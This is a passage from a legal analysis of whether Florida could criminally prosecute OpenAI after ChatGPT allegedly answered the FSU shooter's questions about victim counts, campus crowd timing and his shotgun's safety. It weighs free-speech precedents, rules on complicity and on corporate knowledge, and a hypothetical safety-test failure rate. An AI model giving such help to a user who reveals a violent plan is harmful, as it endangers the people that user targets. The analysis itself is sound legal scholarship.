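- It knew and intended that such people would use the book, as soon as they received it, to plan and commit murder for hire.
- It had in fact assisted Perry.

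The trial judge still ruled for Paladin, partly because he thought *Brandenburg* protected a book that taught murder without inciting it.

Judge J. Michael Luttig (1997), in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.*, reversed that decision for a unanimous panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland. He reasoned that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy, and that detailed instruction in how to kill is not advocacy. His argument about aiding and abetting does not require imminence, because an aider is guilty for having helped. The Free Speech Center's *Hit Man Manual* nevertheless summarises the ruling as placing the book among speech that prepares people for "imminent lawless action".

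Luttig drew on criminal cases, several from the Ninth Circuit. That court had refused to give a seller of drug-making instructions an automatic First Amendment defence. It had also denied *Brandenburg*'s protection to defendants who distributed a computer program for recording and analysing illegal bets, calling the program "too instrumental in and intertwined with" the crime. The betting program is perhaps the closest comparison to a chatbot, though it had a far narrower use than ChatGPT.

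Another of these cases concerned a man who gave seminars against the income tax. Anthony Kennedy wrote the opinion before he joined the Supreme Court. He concluded that the trial judge should have instructed the jury on the First Amendment for the counts where there was evidence that the man had only attacked the tax laws in general, but did not have to for the counts where the man had helped people prepare false returns.

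A publisher that merely knows some of its readers are dangerous may still be protected. Luttig wrote that, to avoid punishing "entirely innocent, lawfully useful speech", the First Amendment may sometimes bar liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that someone could misuse information. He thought this concern was legitimate for publishers with large, undifferentiated audiences. He did not have to decide how far the limit goes, because Paladin had admitted intent.

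Paladin had tried to take the admission back, explaining that it had "intended" criminals to use the book only in the sense of knowing that some would. The trial judge accepted this, but Luttig did not, because a party cannot rewrite an agreed statement of facts on its own. Reason's *Free Speech Takes a Hit* joked that the stipulations may have "aided and abetted the judges who ruled against" the publisher. OpenAI has made no such admission, and its lawyers seem very unlikely to make one.

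Florida could reply that, besides relying on the stipulations, Luttig wrote that a jury could infer Paladin's intent from the book's declared purpose, its promotion of murder, its marketing and its lack of any genuine lawful use. A prosecutor could make a similar argument about WormGPT, a chatbot that its seller advertised to cybercriminals in 2023. The argument does not apply to ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant and people mostly use for ordinary work and study.

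The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and Paladin settled before a jury could decide what the publisher had intended. IBPA's *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case* says Paladin's insurer did not want to risk a trial. Paladin withdrew the book and settled for an undisclosed sum, which Noema's *When The AI Says To Kill* (2026) puts in the millions. The ruling does not bind courts in Florida.

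John Banzhaf, a law professor, nevertheless cited a case of this kind in The College Fix's *Accusations grow over ChatGPT's possible role in Florida State U. shooting*, where he said First Amendment arguments would probably fail in the FSU litigation. He also said that criminal guilt is much harder to prove than civil liability. His prediction seems too confident even for the civil suits, because they resemble *Rice* much less without admissions like Paladin's.

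*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* shows how differently judges treat a publisher with no bad purpose. Two readers needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia that Putnam published. Putnam had neither written nor edited the book, and the court held that it had no duty to check the book's accuracy. The court rejected both the negligence and product liability claims, and said that First Amendment values had guided it.

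OpenAI falls somewhere between the two publishers. It did not set out to help killers, but it has far more control over ChatGPT's answers than Putnam had over the encyclopedia, because it trains the model and can change how it responds. *Winter* is also an imperfect precedent for OpenAI because the encyclopedia's information was allegedly wrong, whereas the objection to ChatGPT's answers is that they were useful to a killer.

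### Volokh on crime-facilitating speech

In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), Volokh argued that cases like *Rice* belong to a much larger category. Crime-facilitating speech gives someone information useful for committing a crime, whether or not the speaker wants the crime to happen. It includes bomb recipes, but also realistic thrillers, articles on computer security flaws and newspaper reports that name a witness.

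Much of this speech is what he calls dual-use. An explanation of how burglars defeat a lock helps burglars, but it also helps people choose a better lock. He thought that even *Hit Man* probably had mostly curious readers who would never hurt anyone. If a state punishes the publisher, all of these harmless readers lose the information.

Volokh would let the state punish speech that substantially facilitates crime if it meets one of three conditions:

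1. The speaker gives it to a few people who, as the speaker knows, are likely to use it to commit a crime or escape punishment.
2. It has virtually no lawful use, as with a list of other people's passwords.
3. It facilitates extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack.

He was quite confident about the condition on known criminals and more tentative about the others. All of this is a scholar's proposal, not settled law.

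Volokh leaves the speaker's intent off the list because he thinks rules based on intent work badly. Purpose is hard to prove, and jurors may guess wrong. Such rules also miss many people who spread dangerous material. After the Paladin suit, several people posted *Hit Man* online for free, and many of them apparently wanted only to resist censorship. A ban on intentional help would not cover them, but a ban that also covered knowing help could include textbooks and newspapers.

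The Supreme Court has since moved in the other direction, upholding the statute in *Hansen* because it required intent. A Florida judge has to follow the Court rather than Volokh, whose article is more useful for explaining why helping one person differs from publishing to the world. A general publication reaches many lawful readers, whereas a speaker who tells a known robber how to get into a bank helps no one else.

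A chatbot doesn't fit clearly on either side of that distinction. ChatGPT is open to the public like a website, but it composes each answer for one user, in response to that user's messages. Florida can argue that the answer is therefore more like private advice than a book. But Volokh's condition also requires the speaker to know that the listener is likely to commit a crime. OpenAI's staff cannot read more than a small fraction of its users' conversations, so the state would need another way to show that the company knew.

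Volokh also made an economic argument against making speakers pay for the crimes they facilitate. Publishers of useful information earn only part of what it is worth to the public, so they will publish too little if they have to bear the full cost of its misuse. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* similarly predicts that chatbot developers will restrict what their models can say if courts impose broad liability for harmful advice. Developers already face nearly 100 liability suits, by one tracker's count.

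### The federal law on bomb-making instructions

After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Congress asked the Justice Department how far it could restrict instructions for making bombs. The department's April 1997 report, which Luttig quoted at length, advised that the government may punish someone who publishes dangerous instructions because they want to facilitate crime. Two years later Congress passed the law now at 18 U.S.C. 842(p).

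The statute covers teaching people to make or use explosives, other destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction, and distributing information on the subject. Teaching is not a crime by itself. A person is guilty only in one of two situations:

- He intends that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence.
- He gives it to a particular person, knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime.

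As Volokh notes, the law requires intent for general publication but only knowledge for help given to a particular person. It therefore doesn't cover a chemistry lecturer who realises that one student in a thousand might misuse the course, but it does cover a tutor whose pupil has told him about a planned bombing. In 2002 a website operator pleaded guilty under the part that requires intent. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the law is constitutional.

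An older law offers Florida some help in federal court. It forbids teaching people to use or make firearms or explosives for use in a civil disorder, and its text covers a teacher who has only "reason to know" of the plan. In *United States v. Featherston* (1972), the Fifth Circuit upheld the convictions of militants who had taught others to make explosives for a "coming revolution". The case is still precedent for federal judges in Florida, because the Fifth Circuit covered the state until 1981, when the Eleventh Circuit took over and adopted the Fifth Circuit's earlier decisions as binding. *Featherston* suggests that actual knowledge can be enough, but the court upheld the law only after reading it to require intent or knowledge, so the case does not support a law that requires no mental state.

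Florida could write a similar law for chatbots, punishing a company that gives a user information while knowing that the user intends a violent crime. Prosecutors would have to prove more than under the recklessness version, which could make a company guilty because of a risk it saw among its users as a whole. In that respect, the recklessness version resembles a law that punishes the chemistry lecturer. Uthmeier's plan is also broader because it covers any kind of information and, as far as anyone has reported, any crime.

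### The FSU answers as each side describes them

OpenAI's main argument is that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available elsewhere. This is a weaker defence to aiding and abetting than it sounds. Someone who looks up a victim's address in the phone book and passes it to the killer is guilty of aiding the murder if he meant to help. The federal bomb-making law has no exception for instructions available in a library. *Hit Man* sent its readers to public records and reference books for some of what they needed, and Luttig still denied it protection.

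Public availability matters more as evidence. If many people look up the same facts, most of them probably have lawful reasons, which supports OpenAI's claim that it was not serving criminals. Public availability also helps show how much difference the answers made. Volokh observed in 2005 that anyone prepared to search a little could find *Hit Man* online, which reduced but did not eliminate the benefit of banning it. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) likewise raises the question of how else Ikner could have got his information.

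In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court set aside damages against a Florida newspaper that had broken a state law by printing a rape victim's name. The police had put the name in a report and left it in their pressroom. The Court saw little use in punishing a newspaper for repeating what the government had released, and it objected that the newspaper was automatically liable for publishing the name, whether or not it was at fault. That objection would be a strong argument against the no-fault version of Florida's plan. The rest of the decision helps OpenAI less, because the state did not supply ChatGPT's answers and the Court was concerned with news of public significance.

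Florida responds that ChatGPT did more than repeat public facts. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), Uthmeier said that Ikner had consulted ChatGPT for advice, and the advice concerned Ikner's own weapon and timetable. Under Volokh's distinction, those details bring the exchange closer to help for one person, which is the strongest part of Florida's case.

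The order of the questions may also have revealed a plan. WUFT's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* (2026) lists some of the questions that the authorities attribute to Ikner. He asked how many victims it takes to attract media coverage, followed up with "What about 3 plus at FSU?", and asked when the student union would be busiest. His last question was about his shotgun's safety mechanism.

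Vandana Joshi's complaint in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) relies most explicitly on the conversations as a whole. She alleges that, taken "cumulatively", they would have led "any thinking human" to see that Ikner was planning to hurt people. This is a widow's claim in a civil suit, not a charge by the state, although Uthmeier's view that the questions should have prompted a warning to the police rests on similar reasoning. OpenAI has told the court that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

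Reason defends OpenAI by pointing out that the questions have innocent explanations. A student who is afraid of a school shooting, for example, might ask what would happen after one at FSU. This defense is convincing for most of the questions individually and less so for the final ones together. However, anyone who reads them now knows that a shooting followed, which makes the pattern look more obvious than it was among the hundreds of questions Ikner reportedly asked.

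It is also uncertain how much the last answer helped Ikner. Joshi alleges that he consulted ChatGPT about the shotgun while parked by the student union, just before he attacked. By her account, the shotgun failed to fire and he shot his victims with a handgun. ChatGPT had allegedly explained the handgun too, so Florida could still argue that the chatbot assisted him, but the state would have to rely on an answer that gave less indication that an attack was imminent.

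Even if a court accepted the whole argument about the sequence, it would show only that a careful reader should have recognised the danger, and perhaps that OpenAI should have built a system able to do so. Ordinary aiding and abetting requires proof that someone wanted to help Ikner, which the argument doesn't provide. Joshi's own complaint alleges that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots", which is close to the opposite of helping on purpose. Under the present exceptions, the answers therefore probably keep their protection, if they are speech at all. Florida's best chance of changing that result is to persuade a court that knowledge of one user's plan is enough, and then to prove that OpenAI had that knowledge.

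Volokh told WUSF, Tampa's public broadcaster, that Uthmeier would face a tough road if he pursued criminal liability, in a story that WUFT carried in May 2026. Volokh's 2005 test also suggests that a prosecution would be difficult. Facts about guns and campus crowds have many lawful uses, and a shooting, however terrible, is not harm on the scale of a nuclear attack. Only the test's remaining condition could apply, which covers speech to listeners whom the speaker knows to be likely criminals.

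Volokh also asked whether people want AI tools to become a surveillance system, "making guesses about whether we might be using them to commit crimes". A company can recognise a plan spread over many questions only if it or its software keeps track of what each user asks. A law that punished companies for missing such plans would therefore give them a strong reason to monitor everyone, including the frightened student in Reason's example.

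## What the company must have known or intended

A company that does not monitor its users will rarely know that one of them is planning a crime. Whether Florida can punish it therefore depends on how little knowledge a criminal law is allowed to require. States can make some acts crimes regardless of the person's mental state, and often do so for acts such as selling contaminated food. The Supreme Court is stricter about laws that punish speech. Its decisions in cases about a bookseller and a stalker are the best guide to what Florida would have to prove.

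### The Los Angeles bookseller

Los Angeles once made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a shop that sold books. A court there sentenced Eleazar Smith, a bookstore owner, to jail over one such book. California's judges read the ordinance to make Smith guilty even if he did not know what the book contained. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Smith v. California* (1959).

Obscenity has no First Amendment protection, so the city was free to ban the book. Justice William Brennan was worried about the ordinance's effect on other books. If a seller can go to jail for any obscene book on his shelves, he will stock only books he has inspected, and nobody can inspect everything a good shop carries. Customers would then lose books that the city could never have banned directly. The city's side compared the ordinance to food and drug laws, under which a distributor can be guilty however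 careful he was. Brennan accepted that a state may treat grocers that way, but not booksellers. He also rejected the argument that booksellers would lie about what they had read, because prosecutors can prove knowledge from the circumstances.

The no-fault version of Florida's law has the same defect, and in one respect it is worse. Smith's book was unprotected regardless of what he knew about it, but facts about guns and campus crowds usually lose their protection, if at all, because of what the speaker knew or wanted. A bookseller can also read a book before putting it on the shelf, whereas ChatGPT generates an answer only after someone asks for it.

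Florida's best reply is that software can check each answer before the user sees it, so nobody at OpenAI needs to read it. OpenAI also trains the model that writes the answers, whereas Smith did not write the books he sold. Brennan left open whether a state might sometimes require a bookseller to investigate further. But filters block some harmless answers and let some harmful ones through. Suppose that one in 100,000 questions about ammunition comes from someone planning a crime. If a company commits an offence whenever it answers that person, but faces no penalty for refusing the other 99,999, it has a strong reason to refuse them all. Better software would reduce this problem but not remove it, because a criminal and a hunter may type the same words.

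The companies can rely on *Smith* only if a court holds or assumes that a chatbot's answers are speech. If a judge concluded that they are not, the judge would have much less reason to treat OpenAI differently from a grocer, who can be convicted of selling contaminated food without knowing it was contaminated.

Justice Hugo Black agreed that Smith should go free but thought the reasoning protected very little, since a city could save its censorship law by adding a few words about knowledge. He had a point, and it applies to Florida. *Smith* probably rules out the no-fault version for answers that count as speech, but Brennan expressly declined to decide which mental state would be enough.

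### Threats and recklessness

The Court came closer to an answer in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Over two years, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a musician, Coles Whalen, who never replied. When she blocked him, he opened new accounts. In one message, he told her to "Die." A Colorado jury convicted him of stalking under an objective standard, which depended on how a reasonable person would take the messages and not on what Counterman understood.

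The Supreme Court set the conviction aside by seven votes to two. Justice Kagan reasoned that people who are unsure how others will take their words, or who fear the cost of a trial, may keep quiet even when they are not threatening anyone. Brennan had raised a similar concern about lawful books. Kagan held that a state must prove the speaker was at least reckless about whether others would see his statements as threatening violence, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *Counterman v. Colorado*.

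Criminal lawyers commonly distinguish three levels of awareness. Someone acts with purpose if he wants a result, with knowledge if he is practically certain it will follow, and recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it. Kagan chose recklessness as a compromise. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought recklessness was too low a standard for threat cases in general, because it could put a teenager in prison for sending violent song lyrics to a classmate. Justice Barrett, in dissent, would have kept the objective test.

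Florida's lawyers would cite *Counterman* to show that a state can punish some speech without proving intent. It is probably their best precedent for the recklessness version, but it isn't a close fit. Counterman wrote the messages himself and chose who would receive them, so any risk he disregarded came from his own words, whereas an AI executive would have disregarded a risk from an enormous number of answers she had never seen. Threats also harm the people who receive them and have little value, so the public loses little if the law deters a few borderline ones. It would lose more if the law deterred answers about how a shotgun's safety works, because most people who ask have a good reason to want to know.

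Kagan kept a stricter rule for incitement, which requires intent, partly because incitement can be close to political argument. Florida can fairly reply that telling someone when a building is busiest is not political argument. But in *Hansen*, the Court read the ban on encouraging illegal immigration to require intent before upholding it. The justices have not decided whether recklessness is enough to punish speech that helps a crime, and a lower court could reasonably go either way.

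Recklessness ordinarily requires that the risk was unjustifiable. The illustration of the recklessness version leaves out that word, but a court would probably apply the requirement anyway. OpenAI would then argue that the benefit to its lawful users justifies a small risk of helping a criminal, and a jury would have to decide whether the company had done enough to keep that risk small.

### Section 777.011

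Uthmeier's current investigation relies on Florida's complicity statute, section 777.011. It covers anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" an offence, if someone commits or attempts it. The helper does not have to be present at the time, according to the statute's text in the Florida Senate's *Principal in first degree* (2024).

The statute does not mention a mental state, but the standard jury instruction, which the Florida District Court of Appeal's *Hayes v. State* (2013) quotes in full, requires a conscious intent that the crime be done. The defendant must also have meant his act or words to help or encourage the crime, and they must actually have incited, caused, encouraged, assisted or advised it. Accidental help is therefore not enough, nor is privately hoping that the crime succeeds.

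This wording dates from the Florida Supreme Court's *Standard Jury Instructions in Criminal Cases (95-2)* (1995). The previous instruction required prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew what was going to happen and intended either to take an active part or to share in an expected benefit. The committee that proposed the change found no basis for the benefit requirement in the statute or the case law, and thought the knowledge requirement demanded too much foresight. In its view, the only intent required is that the offence be committed.

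The change helps prosecutors, because a helper who gains nothing can still be guilty. In April, Uthmeier said people should be held accountable if they knew that tragic events might happen and "still turned a profit", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. But making money from ChatGPT while knowing that somebody will misuse it does not prove that a company intended anyone to be shot. Uthmeier also wanted to find out what people at OpenAI "should have known". That phrase describes negligence, which is a lower standard than recklessness and satisfies neither the Florida instruction nor *Counterman*.

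### A person on the other end of the screen

Uthmeier's prosecutors told him that if a person had been on the other end of the screen, they would charge that person with murder, Law360 reported. Besides the advice on ammunition and crowds, the chatbot told Ikner whether a gun would be useful at short range, Uthmeier said, according to FOX 10 Phoenix. If that is accurate, he can reasonably argue that ChatGPT helped Ikner, even if it didn't encourage him, because the jury instruction also covers someone who assists or advises.

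Intent is the harder part. Suppose a retired firearms instructor who answers strangers' questions by text message had sent Ikner the same answers. He would be innocent if he never suspected anything, but guilty of murder if he wanted the shooting to happen.

Now suppose the instructor realises towards the end that Ikner is probably about to kill people. He does not want anybody to die, but he explains the shotgun's safety anyway, because answering questions is what he does and he would rather not get involved. Under the wording of the instruction, his indifference is not a conscious intent that the murders be done. But jurors may infer intent from what a person knew and did, and few would believe that a man who helped a likely killer had no view on whether the killing should happen. Prosecutors could reasonably charge him and let a jury decide.

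Uthmeier's claim is therefore plausible as a prediction about whom his office would charge, but only if that person had read the questions in order and understood them. Nobody has reported that an OpenAI employee read Ikner's conversations before the attack, and the company says it identified his account after learning of the shooting. Uthmeier imagines a human in ChatGPT's place and so assumes the awareness that his prosecutors would have to find somewhere in the company.

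### How a corporation acquires a mental state

A corporation has no mind, so courts attribute to it what its people know and intend. The Supreme Court approved this approach in 1909, in a case about a railroad that had paid illegal rebates. Under the usual federal rule, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime while doing his job and acts at least partly for the company's benefit. The employee can be junior, and it is generally no defence that the company had forbidden the act. For many serious crimes, the Model Penal Code, a draft that many states have borrowed from, instead requires that the board or a senior manager authorised the offence or recklessly tolerated it. Florida's legislature could write either rule into the new law.

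To convict OpenAI of complicity under the employee rule, prosecutors would have to find someone at the company who meant to help Ikner kill. ChatGPT cannot count as that person, because the law of agency treats a computer program as a tool, not an agent. Treating the program as an employee would not help much either, since the state would then have to prove that a language model intended a murder.

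Some courts have let prosecutors combine what several employees knew. The leading case, *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), concerned a customer who repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several smaller cheques at once. The bank had to report cash withdrawals of that size and did not. The trial judge told jurors that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, so that if three people each understood a different part of the reporting rule, the bank understood all of it. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld the convictions, reasoning that large companies should not escape liability by dividing information among departments.

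Pooling can create guilty knowledge that no person had. Suppose one employee knows that a customer bought fertiliser, and another knows that he rented a truck. Neither has any reason to be alarmed, yet the company "knows" both facts. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a jury instruction that allowed pooling in a civil fraud case against a government contractor, largely because of this kind of concern. Intent is even harder to pool than knowledge, because combining the intentions of employees who each want nothing illegal does not produce an intention to commit murder. Even in the bank's case, the jury had to find separately that the violations were wilful, and there was evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties.

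Supporters of pooling worry that without it a company could protect itself by keeping its safety staff away from its managers. The concern is fair, but the doctrine of wilful blindness already covers the worst cases. A person who believes something is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it counts as knowing it. An executive who told his staff to stop sending him reports about a suspicious user could not rely on his ignorance.

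### A known failure rate

Suppose a company's safety team runs 10,000 test conversations in which a simulated user reveals a plan to hurt someone. The chatbot gives useful help in 50 of them (0.5%). The team writes a report, and the company releases the chatbot. Months later, a man plans a shooting with the chatbot's help, and no employee sees the conversation until the police ask for it.

Some people at the company knew the failure rate, but none of them knew about this man. Pooling their knowledge does not change that, because it can only combine what employees actually know. The conversation was on the company's servers, but storing a message is different from knowing what is in it. A charge of complicity in the shooting would therefore fail, as would a charge under the intent version. Under the no-fault version, the company would be guilty if the answers amounted to participation, whether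 the failure rate was 0.5% or 50%.

To help a particular crime knowingly, a person generally has to know something about that crime, though not every detail. A prosecutor might argue that the rate is enough to prove the company's knowledge. If 10,000 real users a year revealed violent plans and the rate held, about 50 of them would get useful help. The company would be practically certain that this would happen to someone, and practical certainty is the normal definition of knowledge. But a carmaker is just as certain that some of its customers will drive drunk, and nobody thinks that makes it an accomplice.

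The failure rate matters most under the recklessness version. Consider a manager who read the report, knew that a better filter would have caught most of the failures, and released the model without it to meet a deadline. She probably disregarded a serious risk. Because she both knew of the risk and made the decision as part of her job, the state would not need to pool what different employees knew. If the safety team had never sent her the report, she would have made the decision without knowing the risk. Florida would then need to pool the team's knowledge with her decision, or prove that she had avoided asking. If the company had spent six months reducing the rate from 5% to 0.5%, a jury could well find that it had not disregarded the risk.

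Ramsden and Loring (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, take a view closer to Florida's in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*. They argue that automation does not automatically defeat a charge of knowingly facilitating violence if people had the relevant knowledge when they designed the system or set its policies. They compare the investigation to a New Mexico case in which a jury found Meta civilly liable. The evidence there included repeated warnings about specific harms to children, after which Meta kept the designs that contributed to them. A prosecutor would look for similar evidence under the recklessness version, but it would be less useful for proving complicity in a particular murder. The New Mexico jury also did not have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt.

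If criminal liability depends on disregarding a known risk, companies have an incentive not to test their models. Testing reveals risks they could be accused of disregarding, and the measured failure rates would be the best evidence against them. Florida could reduce this incentive by requiring companies to test, or by treating a deliberate failure to test as reckless.

### Supplying a service that criminals use

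Since 2023 the Supreme Court has decided three cases about companies whose products or services other people used to break the law, and the companies won all three.

On 1 January 2017, Abdulkadir Masharipov killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul for the terrorist group ISIS. Relatives of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal statute that covers anyone who aids an act of terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), held that these allegations were not enough. Aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in someone else's wrong, and the companies had offered ISIS the same service they offered everyone else. Their algorithms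 recommended its videos the same way they recommended cooking shows. Thomas noted that a phone company does not ordinarily aid the drug deals its customers arrange by phone.

Florida could distinguish *Taamneh* on its facts. The family did not allege that Masharipov had used any of the platforms, whereas Ikner allegedly consulted ChatGPT until shortly before he attacked. The platforms mostly passed on what ISIS had posted, while ChatGPT wrote its answers for Ikner. These differences matter because, under the sliding scale Thomas endorsed, more direct help makes a guilty mind easier to infer. But there must still be a person who might have had that guilty mind. OpenAI would say that its system treated Ikner like any other user because nobody at the company knew he was different.

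Kagan (2025), in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, relied more directly on the criminal law of complicity. Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they kept supplying dealers who illegally sold guns to cartel traffickers. A federal law protects gun companies from most suits over the criminal misuse of their products, so Mexico tried to use an exception by showing that the companies had aided federal crimes. Kagan held that an aider must take an affirmative step to further the offence and must intend to facilitate it. Mexico had plausibly alleged only that the manufacturers knew some unidentified dealers were breaking the law, which she called indifference. She reasoned that a merchant does not become an accomplice just by knowing that some customers will misuse her goods. A company that knows how often its chatbot fails is in a very similar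 position.

She contrasted the gun companies with a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction the Court had upheld in 1943. The pharmacy sold a small-town doctor between 5,000 and 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, when a typical doctor bought about 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. It gave him discounts, pressed him to buy more and continued after law enforcement warned it. An AI company would be in a similar position if it noticed that one customer was generating thousands of fake bank emails a day and offered him a cheaper plan.

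*Cox v. Sony*, decided in March 2026, is the most favourable of the three cases for OpenAI. Record companies sued Cox, an internet provider, because its subscribers were illegally sharing music. In two years Cox received at least 163,148 notices of infringement linked to its customers' accounts, and it terminated 32 subscribers for infringement. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. As Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains, the Court held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service to infringe. The record companies could prove this by showing that Cox had actively encouraged infringement, or that it had sold a service tailored to infringement without substantial lawful uses, but ordinary internet access met neither test.

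Cox had been told about particular accounts, but no one has shown that OpenAI received a similar warning about Ikner. Under the same test, a general assistant like ChatGPT would easily escape liability, though a chatbot built for fraud might not. Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule for liability was too narrow. She warned that internet providers would no longer realistically face secondary liability for infringement, whatever they knew about their users.

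These decisions would make it difficult to convict OpenAI under ordinary principles of complicity, but they do not stop Florida from changing those principles. The Court interpreted an antiterrorism statute in *Taamneh*, the federal law on aiding and abetting in *Smith & Wesson*, and judge-made copyright rules in *Cox*. None of these decisions is a ruling on the Constitution, so Florida's courts may interpret the state's complicity statute differently.

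New York already has a broader crime, criminal facilitation. A person can commit it by providing the means for a crime while believing he is probably helping someone who intends to commit one. He need not want the crime to happen, and the offence is usually much less serious than the crime he helped. Florida could create a similar offence for chatbot companies. But New York's law still depends on what the helper believed about the person he was helping, so it would not cover a company that knew only its chatbot's failure rate. If Florida went further and punished answers based on general risk, the main obstacle would be the First Amendment, including *Smith* and however courts interpret *Counterman*.

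### Failing to alert the police

Uthmeier's complaint that nobody alerted the police is about an omission. He wanted officers to be able to "make their own criminal threat assessment", WLRN reported. An omission is a crime only where the law imposes a duty to act, even if many people would feel that anyone who had read those questions should have called the police. A parent who lets a child starve is guilty because parents must feed their children, while a stranger who knew about it and did nothing usually is not. In *Taamneh*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of someone who watches a robbery and does not call the police, which does not count as aiding the robber.

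The coverage of Uthmeier's investigation does not mention any law that required OpenAI to report a user's violent plans. The reporting policies that his prosecutors subpoenaed do not create a legal duty, though a company that ignored its own policy would find it harder to deny being reckless. Florida might argue that OpenAI had a duty because its product helped create the danger. Courts do sometimes impose a duty on people who put others at risk, but a defendant ordinarily has to know the facts that call for action, so this argument would still depend on what someone at OpenAI knew.

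Even if a company had a clear duty to report, failing to do so would not make it guilty of murder. Thomas wrote that even if the social media companies had a duty to remove ISIS's content, breaching it would not have turned their distant inaction into knowing and substantial assistance. To punish a failure to report, Florida would have to make it a separate offence with its own penalty.

Florida could create that offence. It already requires people who suspect child abuse to report it. Federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but does not require them to search for it. A chatbot law on the federal model would be fairly modest, and it would have made no difference at FSU unless someone at OpenAI had known about Ikner's questions in time.

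To penalize a company that never noticed a user's plans, Florida would have to require it to look for them. Ramsden and Loring observe that courts have been wary of imposing duties that would require pervasive monitoring, and OpenAI said in April that it would balance safety with "privacy and other civil liberties". The comparison with child abuse material is less helpful than it seems, because those images are illegal whoever sends them and software can match them against known copies. A question about when the student union is busiest is alarming only alongside the user's other questions, so a duty to look for such plans would require the kind of surveillance Volokh warned about.

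## How strictly courts would review the law and its penalties

A state can punish protected speech only if its law passes a constitutional test. *Strict scrutiny* requires the state to prove that its law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. *Intermediate scrutiny* is milder, requiring that the law advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The choice of test often decides the case, because laws seldom pass strict scrutiny but often pass intermediate scrutiny.

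How strictly courts review Florida's law matters most for the no-fault and recklessness versions, because the intent version would mostly cover speech that is already unprotected.

### Conduct, design or words

Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of the speech's content. They apply the milder test if the law is aimed at something else and affects speech only incidentally. A ban on leaflets about guns would face strict scrutiny, while a ban on loudspeakers after 10 p.m. would face the milder test, even though it would prevent some speeches about guns.

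Florida would argue that its law is about running a dangerous product. Releasing a model without a filter, for example, looks like a business decision. The law would also apply to an AI agent that emptied someone's bank account without producing any text or speech.

The companies would argue that guilt depends on what the chatbot said. After a shooting like the one at FSU, the state would have to rely on the chatbot's answers, and a jury would have to read them to decide which had helped the killer. A company could be convicted over an answer about a shotgun's safety catch but not over one on an unrelated subject.

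The best guide to this dispute is *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case about talk therapy. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, treats her clients only by talking to them. Colorado barred counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but let them support a minor who was exploring an identity or changing gender. The lower courts treated this as a regulation of professional conduct and applied the most lenient test. The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one and told the lower courts to review the law again, more strictly.

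Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that speech does not become conduct because a state calls it a "treatment". A law that deals mostly with conduct can still restrict speech when a state applies it to someone's words. California once convicted a man of disturbing the peace because he wore a jacket with an obscene slogan against the draft in a courthouse, and the Court protected him because he had done it only with words. Florida's product argument has the same weakness when the product only answered questions. Uthmeier will find it awkward to attack this reasoning, since he was one of the attorneys general who urged the Court to rule for Chiles.

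Florida could still avoid strict scrutiny under Gorsuch's opinion, which exempts laws that restrict speech only because it is "integrally related to unlawful conduct", such as an offer to sell contraband. He noted that Chiles's speech had no "close causal connection" to a separate crime, because her clients wanted to do something legal. He cited *Giboney* and *Williams*, so Florida would again have to show that ChatGPT's answers were part of the murders and not merely useful to the killer.

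Colorado's law also favoured one opinion over another, which the Court treats as the worst kind of speech regulation. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law based on content but neutral between viewpoints would raise a harder question. She said the Court has often relaxed its test when there was no realistic danger that officials were suppressing ideas. This may be Florida's best argument for milder review, because a ban on helping murderers takes no side in any debate. But Kagan was thinking of health care, and the majority kept strict scrutiny as the general rule for content-based laws.

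Florida's plan is also less neutral than it looks, because it seems to cover every crime under state law. Florida bans most abortions after six weeks of pregnancy and makes it a felony to take an active part in an illegal one. A company might risk prosecution if its chatbot explained how to get abortion pills, but not if the chatbot urged the user to continue the pregnancy.

A law that regulated a chatbot's design, regardless of what the chatbot says, would be much safer in court. Florida could require age checks, limit how long children's sessions last or make companies keep records of their safety tests. A required filter for questions about weapons would be riskier because the law would define it by the subject of the conversation, even if engineers call it a safety setting.

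### The Texas age-check law

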